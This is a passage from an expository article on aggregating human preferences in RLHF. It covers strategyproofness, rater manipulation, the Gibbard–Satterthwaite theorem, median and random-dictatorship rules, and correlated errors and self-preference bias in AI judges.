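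Sampling by population deals with both campaigns and like-minded groups. The developer invites people at random from a reliable list, or recruits each group in proportion to its size. Opening more accounts then doesn't increase anyone's chance of an invitation, and a group that makes up 60% of the population keeps about 60% of the votes. Someone still has to decide which population counts, for example a chatbot's users or everyone its answers affect.

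### AI judges as copies

The equal-vote objection does not apply to AI judges, because capping a model's weight takes nothing away from any person. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that developers now use AI judges to rank models and select preference data. A developer who collects one label each from 100 people and 900 labels from a single model has given that model 90% of the votes.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. To measure how much independent information k judges provide, he used the formula

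n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and n equals k. Exact copies have a φ of 1, so any number of them counts as one judge. Kohli found φ = 0.391 on his main dataset, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

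| | Main dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of AI judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Same measure for humans | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

Kohli estimates that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. Unanimity was also less informative than it seemed, since all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, where independence would predict fewer than one.

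In these figures, an error is any departure from the human majority, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the result does not depend entirely on such cases. Kohli found an effective number of 2.0 when judges chose the better of two responses, which is closer to the task in RLHF.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern with multiple-choice questions that have a definite answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing older judges with better ones may therefore make a panel less diverse. As judges, the models overrated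 systems weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

AI judges also favor models trained on their own output or on text from related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found an average bias score of 19.3% when the trained model had learned from the judge's own output under the same instructions, 8.9% when the text came from a different model in the judge's series, and 2.8% when it came from another series in the same family. A developer who wants AI judges to supplement human raters therefore has to check where the judges come from as well as how many there are.

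## Strategyproofness and how raters gain by misreporting

Someone can gain influence by opening 21 extra accounts, even if they rate honestly from all of them. A rater with a single account can instead try to gain influence by answering falsely. An aggregation rule is strategyproof if answering falsely never gets a rater a result they prefer, whatever the other raters report.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adapts this definition to RLHF. In its model, each of k raters judges n pairs of responses. The developer describes each response by a list of numbers, its features φ, and rater i has a private list of weights θᵢ, one for each feature. The rater's reward for a response is the weighted sum θᵢ · φ. An honest rater chooses between two responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for these rewards. A dishonest rater picks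 false weights θ′ᵢ and answers as someone with those weights would.

Write Uᵢ(θ) for the true reward that rater i can expect from the trained policy after answering from the weights θ. The rule is strategyproof if, for every rater, every false list of weights and every set of answers from the other raters,

Uᵢ(θᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(θ′ᵢ).

A mechanism is ε-strategyproof if Uᵢ(θᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(θ′ᵢ) − ε, meaning no rater can gain more than ε by lying. Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions call the largest possible gain from lying "regret", and An and Du warn that regret is easy to underestimate. An algorithm has to search for the most profitable lie, and a weak search can miss it.

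Kleine Buening and colleagues define a lie as a false list of weights, even though raters only choose between responses. They chose this definition to distinguish manipulation from correction. An honest Bradley–Terry rater sometimes picks the response they like less. If changing individual answers counted as lying, a rater who went back and reversed those choices would be a manipulator, even though the corrected answers show their preference more clearly. Defining lies by weights also leaves out lies that follow a pattern no list of weights would produce.

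Under this definition, raters can exaggerate by being more consistent. A rater whose true reward gap is 1 can report a gap of 3 by picking the better response 95% of the time instead of 73%.

Strategic misreporting differs from error and sabotage. A careless rater has no aim, and a saboteur may want to do damage without caring which response wins. Methods for corrupted feedback, such as Mandal's, assume that only a limited share of comparisons are false, but assume nothing about their purpose. Strategyproofness assumes that every rater may lie, but only to get a result they prefer. It therefore doesn't protect against carelessness, or against people who sincerely want a chatbot to give harmful answers.

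Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave out the noisy comparisons and have each rater report their weights directly. They describe strategyproof rules in terms of menus, where a rater's menu is the set of all results they could bring about by changing their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A rule is strategyproof if and only if an honest report always gets each rater their favorite result on their menu.

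### Two raters and two responses

Kleine Buening and colleagues first examine Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that estimates each rater's rewards separately. With enough data, it chooses the policy with the highest total reward. Their example has two raters, two responses (a and b), and two features, which could be thought of as detail and warmth.

| | Response a, features (1/2, 1/2) | Response b, features (3/4, 0) |
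|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total from honest reports | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after rater 1's false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Response a wins if both raters are honest, but b wins if rater 1, who cares only about detail, pretends to dislike warmth. Rater 1's true reward then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while rater 2's falls from 1/2 to zero. Rater 1's menu contains both responses, so a strategyproof rule would have to choose b when rater 1 reports honestly.

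The lie would be hard to spot, because rater 1 does prefer b. An honest rater 1 would choose b in 56% of comparisons with a, and the false weights raise this to 68%. Reporting the weights (3, 0) would also work, since b would then win by 2.25 to 2. A developer could stop this second lie from working by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, but the original lie would still work. Rescaled to length 1, its weights give b a reward of 0.53, which is more than the 0.50 that rater 2 contributes to a.

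MaxMin-RLHF, which chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off rater, fails in a similar way. Suppose rater 2's weights are now (1/2, 1/2), so that rater 2 values a at 0.5 and b at 0.375. With honest reports, a wins because it gives both raters 0.5. If rater 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to give rater 1 nothing, and b wins because the worst-off rater appears to get 0.375.

Rater 1 would gain here by reporting a weaker interest in everything. With the weights (0.7, 0), rater 1 appears to get only 0.35 from a, less than rater 2 gets from b. Exaggerating a liking for b would not help, since only the lowest reward counts. Raters can therefore gain by exaggerating how much they care when the rule maximizes the total, and by appearing badly off when it protects the worst-off.

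A single dishonest rater can also make the result much worse for a large group. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case with three features, in which each rater's weight vector has a length of at most 1. Suppose there are 101 raters. Rater 1 values response b at 0.01 and a at zero, while each of the other 100 values a at about 0.01 and b at zero. With honest reports, a wins by a total of about 1 to 0.01. However, b also scores very highly on a feature that nobody cares about. If rater 1 claims to care only about this feature, with the maximum weight of 1, b wins by a tiny margin and the raters' true total reward falls by 99%.

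Rater 1 gains only 0.01 from this lie, so a small ε limits the incentive to lie but not the damage a lie can do to others. The example only works because the other raters' preferences are so weak that one rater can claim to care as much as all of them combined. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same length would prevent this exaggeration.

### Borda and lies about other responses

Ordinary RLHF pools all raters' comparisons instead of estimating each rater's rewards separately. The pooled fit ranks responses by Borda score. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this may give raters an incentive to misreport, as voters have under the Borda count. For example, suppose three raters compare three responses.

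| | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2: a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 3: b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total from honest reports | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total if rater 1 reports a, c, b | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With honest reports, a and b get equal fitted rewards. If rater 1 pretends to prefer c to b, a's fitted reward exceeds b's by 0.47. With β = 10, training then multiplies the odds of a against b by about 108. Voting theorists call this tactic burying. Rater 1 lies only about b and c, so a developer checking for suspicious support for a would find none.

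The tactic can backfire. Suppose rater 2 instead ranks the responses c, a, b. Honest reports then produce a three-way tie, and the same lie makes c, rater 1's least preferred response, win. To gain by lying, rater 1 needs to know something about the other raters' preferences. Under a strategyproof rule, raters would have no reason to seek this knowledge, because it would not help them.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

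Other voting rules have the same weakness. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that voters can manipulate any reasonable voting system. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved this for systems that do not use chance, and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently. Their theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. For any such rule, at least one of these statements is true:

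- Some voter can gain by misreporting in some election.
- One voter is a dictator, who always gets their favorite among the candidates that can win.
- At most two candidates can ever win.

With two candidates, majority voting is strategyproof, because the only possible lie is to vote for the candidate you like less. With three or more, voters can also lie about candidates they don't expect to win, as rater 1 did about c.

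Rules that use chance offer only a few more possibilities. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives three strategyproof examples, which he himself calls unattractive:

1. Draw one ballot at random and elect the candidate it ranks first.
2. Draw two candidates at random and let the voters' ballots decide between them by majority.
3. Flip a coin to choose between these two procedures.

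He proved that every strategyproof rule of this type is a random mixture of "unilateral" rules, under which only one voter's ballot matters, and "duple" rules, under which only two fixed candidates can win. The theorem covers rules that turn rankings without ties into probabilities of winning. Such a rule is strategyproof if voters can never raise their expected utility by reporting a false ranking, for any utilities consistent with their true ranking.

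Two corollaries apply when there are at least three candidates. First, a strategyproof rule that never elects a candidate when all voters prefer some other candidate must be a random dictatorship, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and elects that voter's favorite. Second, if the rule also never produces a lottery when all voters prefer some other lottery, it must be an ordinary dictatorship.

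Random dictatorship fails this last requirement because it can miss a good compromise. Suppose two voters each value their own favorite at 1, the other's favorite at 0 and a third candidate at 0.9. If each voter is equally likely to be the dictator, each has an expected value of 0.5, although both would get 0.9 from the third candidate.

### Why strategyproofness can cost a factor of k

Kleine Buening and colleagues use compromises like this one to show how much strategyproofness can cost in RLHF. They prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof rule achieves only about 1/k of the total reward that the best policy would give the k raters. Unlimited data would not help. The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem:

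1. Each candidate becomes a response to the same prompt and gets a feature of its own, so that raters can attach any reward to any response.
2. Each voter becomes a rater who values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and the rest at almost nothing, in the order of the voter's ranking.
3. The response that the RLHF rule chooses becomes the winner of the election. If no rater can gain by lying about rewards, no voter can gain by lying about their ranking, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

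Suppose first that the rule doesn't use chance. If one rater is a dictator, the dictator's favorite may be everyone else's last choice, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The rule then picks a response with a total reward of about 1, when another would have given about k. If instead only two responses can ever win, all the raters may find both of them almost worthless.

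In the proof for rules that use chance, every rater has a different favorite but the same second choice. With ten raters, the shared second choice has a total reward of almost 10, while each favorite is worth 1 to one rater and almost nothing to the rest. Unilateral rules may pick only favorites. Duple rules might pick the shared second choice, but each can only choose between two responses. If enough responses could serve as the shared second choice, at least one of them has almost no chance of winning through a duple rule, and the proof uses that one.

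A random dictatorship picks one of the k raters uniformly at random and uses that rater's favorite response. If rewards are never negative, each rater can therefore expect at least 1/k of the reward the best policy would give them, so a developer need not lose more than a factor of k.

The worst case requires unusual preferences. For rules that use chance, each rater has a different favorite that is almost worthless to everyone else, but all raters like one other response nearly as much as their own favorite. The loss is smaller when many raters agree. If 900 raters form three equal groups with identical tastes within each group, a random dictatorship gives every rater their favorite at least a third of the time. The loss is then at most a factor of 3, compared with 900 under the general bound.

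The bound also assumes that raters may have any preferences, that the rule is exactly strategyproof and that the developer doesn't pay raters for honesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the features and accepting a small ε, which lets them use a median-based rule.

The proof is less secure for rules that use chance and respond to how strongly raters feel as well as to how they rank the responses. The construction shows only that raters with the particular rewards in step 2 would be honest, while Gibbard's 1977 theorem requires honesty from voters with any utilities that fit their ranking. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on Gibbard's 1978 theorem in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, which goes beyond rankings but assumes that each participant has a finite number of possible reports. A rule that learns exact weights allows infinitely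 many. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that explicitly describing all strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected utility is a long-standing open problem. The factor of k is therefore firmly established only for rules that avoid chance or use rankings alone.

### Do raters misreport strategically?

Raters have a reason to lie only if they care what the trained model does. A contractor who compares responses for a wage may never use the model. The employer can test contractors with questions whose answers it already knows and stop hiring those who do badly. Contractors may then give the answer they think the employer expects, even when they disagree with it, but they do this to keep their jobs, not to steer the model. According to Cai and Li, contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are infeasible for anonymous users.

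Users have more at stake because they will live with the model's behaviour, and an organised group may have a great deal to gain. A company may want a chatbot to recommend its products, and a political movement may want it to repeat the movement's view of events. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated raters alongside inattentive ones, and adds that the contracting process affects who becomes a rater.

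In experiments, people changed their behaviour when they knew that an AI system would learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. Those who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money.

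The participants gave up real money, so they probably weren't just trying to look good. But they kept behaving this way after the researchers told them that their choices no longer trained the AI, which suggests they were acting more from habit than calculation. They also used their influence to promote fairness, but Treiman told WashU that "other people might have different agendas."

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found more deliberate behaviour in an online experiment. Participants behaved differently depending on what the researchers told them about how a recommendation algorithm worked and whether they would receive personalised recommendations. In a survey afterwards, they described doing the same on platforms they normally use, sometimes to help the algorithm and sometimes to hide information from it.

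In these cases, however, each person was shaping their own recommendations. A rater who supplies a few of the many thousands of comparisons used to train a shared chatbot can expect to gain much less by lying. Strategic lying is more likely when the dataset is small, when the model adapts to individual users, or when many people coordinate. Strategyproofness rules out gains only when one rater lies alone, so members of a group may still gain by lying together.

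### Raters without fixed preferences

All these results assume that each rater has fixed preferences, which they can report or hide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many raters have no such preferences, at least on questions about values. They draw on six decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

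They tested this idea on two datasets in which people had scored items from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and the chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

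PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. It includes three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

These inconsistencies did not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have used them to screen out these raters in advance.

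This does not prove that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favor strict raters over lenient ones who are just as sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also studied scores rather than comparisons, and acknowledge that comparing two concrete responses can be easier, especially when one is clearly better.

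The definition of strategyproofness is hard to apply to raters with unstable preferences, because it measures a rater's gain by their true weights. The Bradley–Terry model allows for randomness in a rater's choices between responses, but not for weights that change with the wording of a prompt. If a rater's view of a request depends on its phrasing, there may be no single set of weights by which to judge whether lying made them better off.

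A developer could apply the definition to whatever the rater prefers at the moment of answering. A strategyproof rule would then give the rater no reason to misstate that preference, but the trained model would still depend on which wording the rater saw.

Filtering for consistency also does little to stop strategic raters. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a strategic rater answers every question using the same false set of weights, so they can be as consistent as any honest rater. Removing inconsistent raters would leave the strategic rater in the dataset with a larger share of the votes.

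Unstable raters also make it easier for a determined minority to win. Suppose 100 people vote between two responses, of whom 90 have no real opinion and choose at random, while the other 10 all want the same one. The response the 10 want gets an outright majority about 83% of the time. The 10 can vote honestly, and lying would not help them, because majority voting between two responses is strategyproof.

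## Medians, question-by-question votes and random dictatorship

Gibbard's theorems show that few rules are strategyproof when voters may rank the candidates in any order. Real preferences often have more structure. When raters decide how long a chatbot's answers should be, each may have a favorite length and like an answer less the further it is from that length, in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that when preferences are single-peaked, some strategyproof rules use neither a dictator nor chance, and that all of these rules are generalized medians.

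### Why exaggeration moves a mean but not a median

Suppose five raters want answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 900 words. The mean is 380 and the median is 300. If the developer uses the mean, the rater who wants 900 words can get that length by reporting 3,500. The same report would not change the median, because two raters still want less than 300 words and two still want more. This rater could move the median only by reporting less than 300, which would make the answers shorter.

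Moulin's theorem covers rules that look only at the raters' favorite points, treat all raters alike and never pick a result when everyone would prefer another. With n raters, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n favorite points and n − 1 fixed extra ballots, which the designer chooses in advance. In the example there are four extra ballots:

- With two at each end of the scale, they cancel out and leave the ordinary median.
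- With all four at zero, the rule picks the shortest favorite, 100 words.
- With all four at 350 words, the rule picks 350 unless every rater is on the same side of it, in which case it picks the favorite closest to 350. This is the false-name-proof rule with a fixed default that Todo and co-authors described.

RLHF doesn't fit this theorem directly, because raters compare pairs of responses and a developer has to estimate what the raters want. Responses also differ in many ways, and a median taken separately for each feature is not always strategyproof.

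### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to RLHF in an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). With k raters, n comparisons from each and d features, it works as follows.

1. Fit a separate list of weights to each rater's comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Around each fit, draw a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights from which the rater answered. Its size is proportional to about √(d/n), so it shrinks as the rater makes more comparisons.
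3. Pick one list of weights from each rater's set and take the median of each feature's weight across raters. Repeat this for every possible pick. The results form a set C of possible medians.
4. For each policy, find the member of C that gives it the lowest expected reward.
5. Choose the policy for which this worst case is best.

If z(π) is the average list of features in the responses that a policy π produces, the algorithm picks the π that maximizes

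min θ · z(π), where the minimum runs over all θ in C.

The worst case keeps the algorithm from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data say little about it.

The first guarantee limits what a rater can gain by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain of rater i is at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Halving this limit takes about four times as many comparisons from each rater. The factor κᵢ is large if the pairs shown to rater i hardly differ in some feature that a policy could change. Raters can't inflate κᵢ, because it depends only on which pairs the developer shows them.

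Some incentive to lie remains because the estimates are uncertain. Suppose a policy can set a feature anywhere from −1 to 1. One rater's weight on the feature is known to be 0.5 and another's −0.5. A third rater's true weight is 0.1, but its confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4. The median could then be positive or negative, so the cautious choice is to leave the feature at 0. If the third rater answers like someone with a weight of 1, the whole interval becomes positive, the median is 0.5 and the feature goes to 1, so the rater gains 0.1. Raters with strong preferences gain nothing from this kind of lie because their intervals don't include zero, and raters with weak preferences have little to gain.

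The second guarantee concerns social welfare. If all raters are honest, then with high probability the average reward per rater falls short of the best policy's by at most

constant × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the rater with the worst coverage. The first term comes from using a median instead of a mean and shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimation error. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate in a way that can never hurt them, because such raters still never claim to dislike a feature that they like.

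Because of the factor of k in the second term, that term approaches zero only if the number of comparisons per rater grows faster than the square of the number of raters. With 100 raters and ten features, k√(d/n) drops to 0.1 only when each rater has made ten million comparisons. The algorithm probably needs far fewer. The median of the raters' estimated weights for a feature can't be off by more than the largest error in any one rater's estimate, however many raters there are. But the bound adds up all the raters' possible errors, so it gets worse even when raters with identical tastes join, although their comparisons should improve the estimate.

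### A majority vote on each feature

The limit on lying requires a strong assumption about the available policies. Their feature averages must fill a box, which means the developer can set each feature anywhere between its lowest and highest value regardless of the others. If the features are detail and warmth, some policy must produce answers with the most detail and the most warmth, another the most detail and the least warmth, and so on.

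In a box, the best policy for any list of weights sets every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative weight to its minimum, regardless of the size of the weights. Without estimation error, the algorithm therefore needs only the sign of each median. With an odd number of raters, this sign is positive exactly when most raters give the feature a positive weight, so the rule reduces to a separate majority vote on each feature, in which raters say whether they want more of it or less. Each vote has only two options, and the rule is exactly strategyproof.

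*Aggregation* describes the wider family of such rules, called voting by committees. Each issue has its own list of groups that are large enough to carry it. If voters' views on one issue don't depend on the outcome of the others, these are the only strategyproof rules under which every combination of outcomes is possible. The chapter warns that they are generally not efficient. Suppose three raters have these weights for three features, each of which can range from −1 to 1:

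| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Reward if all are at 1 | Reward if all are at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

For each feature, two of the three raters want more of it, so the vote sets all three features to 1. Yet all three raters would prefer the outcome with every feature set the opposite way.

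The box assumption often fails because, as the chapter also notes, a very helpful response may necessarily carry some risk of harm. When features trade off like this, the size of the weights matters again and raters can gain by exaggerating. Suppose we add a third rater to the earlier example, where response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0).

| | Reward for a | Reward for b |
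|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, weights (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, weights (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rater 3, weights (2, 0.6) | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| Median of honest reports, (1, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Median if rater 1 reports (2, 0), which is (2, 0.6) | 1.30 | 1.50 |

When the raters report honestly, the median favors a, although raters 1 and 3 prefer b. Rater 1 can get b by claiming to care twice as much about detail.

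The assumption is also why the algorithm can avoid the factor-of-k loss that the lower bound establishes for strategyproof rules. In the proof of that bound, each response has its own feature, so a policy can produce more of one feature only by producing less of another.

### When the mean and the median disagree

Kleine Buening and colleagues report that their algorithm converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. A skewed population shows that this can't always be true. Suppose there is one feature, which a policy can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and that 90% of the raters give it a weight of −0.1 and 10% give it a weight of 2. The mean weight is 0.11 and the median is −0.1.

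The best policy sets the feature to 1 and gives an average reward of 0.11, while the median rule sets it to −1 and gives −0.11. More raters don't help, because the sample median converges to −0.1. More comparisons don't help either, because the median rule chooses −1 even when the developer knows every weight exactly.

The first term of the welfare bound is supposed to cover the gap between median and mean. An early version of the proof assumes that the raters' weights are independent draws from a population without extreme outliers, and concludes that few raters can be far from the mean. But even without extreme outliers, most raters can be moderately far from the mean on the same side, as in this example, where 90% of them are 0.21 below it. The abstract of the final conference paper gives only one condition for convergence, policy coverage, which is perfect in this example.

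The result needs a further condition on the raters. It is enough for the mean and the median to be equal, as they are when preferences for each feature are spread symmetrically around the average. If feature averages fill a box, the mean and the median only need to have the same sign for each feature. They may have opposite signs when a minority cares a great deal about something that most people mildly dislike, such as answers in a minority language or detailed safety warnings.

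No strategyproof rule could solve the problem in this example. With one feature, everyone who wants more of it prefers the highest setting available to them, whether their weight is 2 or 0.01. Such a rule therefore cannot respond to how strongly the minority feels.

### Voting on questions instead of features

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box assumption by holding votes on the questions a model will face. They assume the deployed model repeatedly chooses between two given options. In each question, the options differ by a list of features α, and a model with weights θ picks the first option with the Bradley–Terry probability p = σ(θ · α).

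They summarise everything the model does by its impact,

ψ = average over questions of (p − 1/2) × α.

The impact ψ measures how much more of each feature the model's choices have, on average, than choices made by coin toss. If two answers always differ by two units of detail and the model always picks the more detailed one, its impact on detail is 1. A rater with weights θₙ gains θₙ · ψ over coin tossing, so two models with the same impact are equally good for every rater.

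The paper calls the set of all possible impacts the impact space. Each question contributes a line segment that runs from always choosing one option to always choosing the other, and the impact space is the set of all sums of one point from each segment. It is convex and symmetric around zero. Every impact in its interior corresponds to exactly one list of model weights, apart from differences in weights that don't affect how the model answers any question. A model can get arbitrarily close to points on the edge with ever larger weights.

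To maximize social welfare, a developer would pick the point of this space that lies farthest in the direction of the raters' average weights. As with the methods in the previous section, raters could change that average by exaggerating. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead propose voting by issues:

1. Use each rater's reported weights to work out which option they prefer in every question.
2. For each question, turn these votes into a number from −1 to 1, where 1 means always choosing the first option and −1 always choosing the second. Any formula will do if an extra vote for an option never counts against it and a unanimous vote settles the question.
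3. Add up the results over all questions to get a target impact, and deploy a model that has it.

A rater does best by reporting honestly because their total gain is a sum over questions, and on each question a false vote can only move the result away from the option they prefer. A single honest report votes for the preferred option on every question. Exaggerating a preference has no effect because only its direction counts.

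In the example with detail and warmth, the only question is whether to choose a or b. Raters 1 and 3 vote for b, so b wins under majority rule without anyone lying. The features still trade off, but the developer can settle each question independently of the others, so the votes have the box structure that the features lack.

The model that reaches the target impact need not answer each question as the raters voted. Suppose there is one feature and two equally common questions, and the options differ in that feature by 1 unit in the first question and 3 units in the second. If 60% of raters want more of the feature and the formula follows the share of votes, the target is to choose the option with more of it 60% of the time in both questions. The single model with the same impact chooses that option about 54% of the time in the first question and 62% in the second. Raters get the same total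 amount of the feature either way, which is all they are assumed to care about. A rater who cared about the first question for another reason would notice the difference.

The approach also requires knowing which questions users will ask and how often. A chatbot writes its own answers, so a list of two-option questions is only a rough model of its work. Training usually changes the network's internal features, and the guarantees then hold only approximately.

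### Many dictators in one model

The formula in step 2 can be a majority vote or a random dictatorship, in which an option with 60% support wins 60% of the time. Drawing one rater for each question and following that person's vote has the same average effect as drawing a single rater once and deploying that rater's ideal model.

Under random dictatorship with 100 raters, each with an equal chance of being picked, a rater's menu consists of whatever the other 99 contribute, plus 1% of any behaviour the rater might want. The designer can choose unequal chances, but has to fix them before seeing the reports. Random dictatorship is only one of many strategyproof rules here, because raters' preferences are weighted sums of features. If raters could have any preferences, Gibbard's theorem would rule out almost all the others.

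A developer could implement random dictatorship by training a separate model for each rater and picking one at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same average impact, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The model's random choice between answers replaces the random choice of rater.

Random dictatorship can still lose almost all of the available welfare. Suppose two raters disagree strongly about detail, with weights of 1 and −1, but both give warmth a weight of 0.1. Suppose also that the questions trade off detail against warmth in every proportion, so that the impact space is nearly a circle of radius 1. The best compromise is to ignore detail and maximize warmth, which gives each rater a gain of 0.1. But each rater's ideal model chooses almost entirely on detail. When the rule mixes the two models, their effects on detail cancel out and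 only a little warmth remains, so the average gain is about 0.01. If the weights for warmth were 0.01, the rule would achieve only about 1% of the best possible gain.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove in general that the loss has no upper bound when there are at least two dimensions and more than one rater counts toward welfare. The earlier guarantee that each of k raters gets at least 1/k of what the best policy would give them is consistent with this because it assumes rewards are never negative, while impact is measured against a coin toss and can be negative. In the skewed population, for instance, random dictatorship sets the feature to −0.8 on average, and the average gain is −0.088. This is slightly better than the majority's −0.11 but still worse than tossing coins.

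They also show that the loss is small when raters' weights are close to the average, and they measure it on four datasets of real choices. In the kidney dataset, people chose which of two patients should get a transplant. In the 412 Food Rescue dataset, 19 people connected with a food charity chose who should receive donations. Moral Machine contains dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare. Community Alignment contains comparisons of chatbot responses, and the analysis covers the 2,387 raters who made at least 20 comparisons.

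| Dataset | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average lead of the majority side | Accuracy in predicting a rater's other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The losses are relative to the policy with the highest total welfare. A lead of 60 points means raters split 80 to 20 on a typical question. The rule loses less where raters agree more, as the theory predicts, and none of the datasets comes close to the worst case.

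These percentages depend on how well the fitted weights describe people. For Moral Machine, the fitted probabilities predicted raters' other choices worse than a coin toss on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Some of the apparent disagreement in that dataset, and therefore some of the 41.8%, may be noise. The best total also gives more influence to consistent raters, because consistent answers produce larger weights. If consistency reflects patience more than strength of feeling, the true loss could be larger or smaller.

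Of the rules Wojtowicz and colleagues compared, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly when choices were close to deterministic. But it left some of the raters in Community Alignment worse off than coin tosses would have, as did pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare. A developer can prevent this by maximizing welfare subject to a minimum for each rater, which gives extra weight to anyone who would fall below it. But the extra weight depends on what raters report. Protecting the worst-off rater as far as possible is a special case of this approach, and raters can exploit it by appearing badly off, as the MaxMin example in the previous section showed.

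Random dictatorship gives every preference proportional influence, including harmful ones. If 1% of raters want a chatbot to insult its users, the chatbot will do so in about 1% of the relevant cases, whereas under a majority vote it never would. Random dictatorship also rewards raters for creating extra accounts, since each account gives them another chance of being selected.

Kim et al. (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, pursue a similar idea of proportional influence but replace strategyproofness with a weaker axiom they call population-bounded manipulability. They design policies that reflect the sizes of the groups holding different preferences. Their method has a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares toward the response that beats all others head to head, if one exists. A developer could use it to reduce the influence of small groups with unpopular demands,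 but this would make the policy less proportional.

### When pooled RLHF rewards lying

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled RLHF can be a random dictatorship. This seems at first to contradict the earlier finding that the pooled fit is a Borda count, which voters can manipulate.

Their argument starts from the same balance between predicted and observed choices that produced the Borda result. Once the model is fitted, its predicted choices match the observed ones on average, with each question weighted by the features at stake. If each question is as common in training as it will be in use, the model's impact is therefore the same as if every question were decided by picking one of the raters who labeled it at random and following that rater's choice.

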